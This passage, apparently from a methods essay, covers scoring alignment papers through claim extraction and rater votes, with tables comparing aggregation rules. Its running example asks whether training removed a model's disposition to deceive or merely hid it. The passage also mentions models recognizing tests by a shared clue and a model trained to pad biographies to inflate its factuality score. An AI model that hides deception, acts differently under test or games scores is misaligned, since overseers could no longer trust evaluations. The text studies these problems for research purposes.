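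A developer can reduce the risk by using two extractors, one with instructions from each school, and comparing their lists. A claim that appears on only one list goes back to the author. Raters could also restate the few most important claims before they vote, as in the paraphrase protocol. Spelling out each reading should help, since Liu and colleagues found that people agreed far more once a sentence was rewritten to allow only one reading.

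### Combining the scores

If a paper's score is a plain average, padding can raise it. Suppose the paper with the equivocal sentence adds seven undisputed details, such as the number of test questions and the size of the model, and both schools give each one 0.9. The average rises from 0.43 to 0.76, just above that of the open version without padding.

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed how easily a model can learn to raise its factuality score with obvious statements. They trained a small model to write biographies full of them, and its FActScore rose from 54% to 83%. Their filter drops any claim that another claim implies, and gives more weight to claims that would surprise someone who knew only trivial facts, such as that the subject is a person. With the filter, the ordinary biographies scored 50% and the padded ones 36%.

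The filter would help less in a research paper, where the size of the model is irrelevant to the dispute but neither trivial nor implied by another claim. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) instead weight claims by their importance for answering a question. If a long answer about the solar system says there are nine planets, its FActScore hardly drops, because most of its other statements are still true. When they falsified the key information in answers to questions of this kind, the average FActScore fell from 82.6% to 76.6%, while a score that counted only the vital claims fell from 72.8% to 48.7%.

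The vital claims were harder to identify for open-ended requests, such as one for a person's biography, and the score fell only from 82.7% to 75.4%. A developer should therefore weigh claims against a specific question, such as "Did training remove the disposition to deceive, or hide it?" The two rival readings then become the vital claims, with the measurement as background.

*MAD-Fact* (2025) gives a formula for weighted precision that adapts easily to two schools. If wᵢ is the weight of claim i, and aᵢ and bᵢ are its approval rates in the two schools, the score is

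Σ wᵢ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

The table compares this rule with others. In the weighted column, a claim that answers the disputed question counts three times as much as any other.

| Version | Average | Harmonic mean | Weighted average | Lowest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivocal, both readings listed | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.2 |
| Equivocal, with seven agreed details added | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.2 |
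| Removal | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.2 |
| Open | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.6 |

The open version stays ahead under both the weighted average and the harmonic mean, which low values pull down more than they do an ordinary average, but padding still doubles the equivocal paper's score. Only the lowest claim's score is unaffected by padding. *CREDENCE* (2026) uses a similarly strict rule for fact-checking, under which one refuted part refutes the whole.

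The strict rule is vulnerable to rating mistakes. If raters wrongly reject a sound claim 5% of the time, a paper with 20 sound claims has a 64% chance of having at least one rejected. Hu and colleagues use the harmonic mean for this reason. A better compromise might be to take the lowest score among the two or three claims that answer the disputed question and require only that the rest be accurate.

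Someone has to decide which claims those are, and Wanner and colleagues leave open where the weights should come from. Basing them on how much the schools disagree would be a mistake, because both schools give the open version's central claim 0.6, so its weight would be zero. Members of both schools could instead agree on the question, and on what would count as an answer, before anyone sees the paper.

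None of these rules stops an author from leaving the question out, because a paper that reports only the measurement scores 0.9 on all of them. The developer therefore also has to check whether the paper answers the question, which is harder to automate than finding errors. When Wanner and colleagues deleted the key information from answers to definite questions, the share of answers flagged for missing something vital rose only from 54% to 68%.

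### Claims that depend on one another

A paper can mislead even if every claim in it is sound. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a paragraph about Dick Hanley that mixes statements about a man in American football with statements about a swimmer of the same name. Wikipedia supports every statement, so the paragraph gets a FActScore of 100%. An alignment paper could mislead in a similar way by using one word in two senses. If "deception" means false answers in one paragraph and a hidden goal in the next, raters might approve each claim separately, while a reader of the whole paper mistakes a fall in false answers for a fall in hidden goals. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, makes the general point that splitting a text into claims may not preserve what the text implies, even when it preserves truth.

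A related problem arises when results share a weakness. Suppose a paper reports that deception fell on three tests, and each result is twice as likely if training removed the disposition to deceive as if it hid it. A reader who starts at even odds and treats the tests as independent doubles the odds three times, to 8 to 1, or 89% confidence in removal. But if the model recognized all three tests by the same clue, the second and third results add nothing, and confidence should be 67%. Both schools could still approve each result at 0.9, so the individual scores would not show which confidence is right.

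Bowkis and colleagues consider this a general weakness of methods that break alignment research into smaller questions, because existing methods have no satisfactory way to recombine uncertain answers that are correlated. They add that splitting helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. In the running example, the measurement is easier to judge, but the claim that training removed the disposition is just as hard as before because it is the original dispute.

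The extractor can at least make the connections between claims explicit. Words such as "therefore", "despite" and "showing" usually signal a claim about how other claims relate, and the extractor should list that claim separately. For the paper with three tests, the list would include "The three tests do not share a weakness that could explain all three results." School B would probably reject this claim, which would show where the argument depends on an assumption.

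Raters should also vote on the whole paper before they see the list of claims. The equivocal sentence scores far higher as a whole than either of its central readings does alone, while the open version scores the same as its central claim. A large gap between the whole paper's score and its central claim's score is a good reason to look for an equivocal conclusion, though it could also mean that raters forgave one claim they disliked in a paper they otherwise admired.

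### The cost in expert time

Min and colleagues paid freelancers 15 to 25 dollars an hour, or about 4 dollars per biography, which implies 10 to 16 minutes of work on each. The biographies contained 26 to 41 facts on average, so each fact took roughly 20 to 30 seconds. Judging what an experiment shows about deception would take longer than looking up a birthplace, and one minute per claim seems a cautious guess.

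Suppose the developer splits only the abstract and conclusion, about 20 sentences. Claimify found claims in 58% of the sentences it processed and extracted 3.3 from each of those, which would give

20 × 0.58 × 3.3 ≈ 38 claims

Twenty raters would need almost 13 hours in total to vote on these claims, plus time to read the paper. Voting on eight drafts of the same paper would take about 100 hours. Giving each claim to only five raters per school would halve the voting time, but a single vote would then move a school's approval rate by 0.2.

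To save time, it would be better for a developer to have raters judge the two most important claims in each of the eight drafts than to hold a vote on whole drafts and split only the winner. The equivocal draft wins a vote on whole drafts, so the open draft's claims would never be scored. At one minute per claim, judging two claims from every draft takes twenty raters a little over five hours combined.
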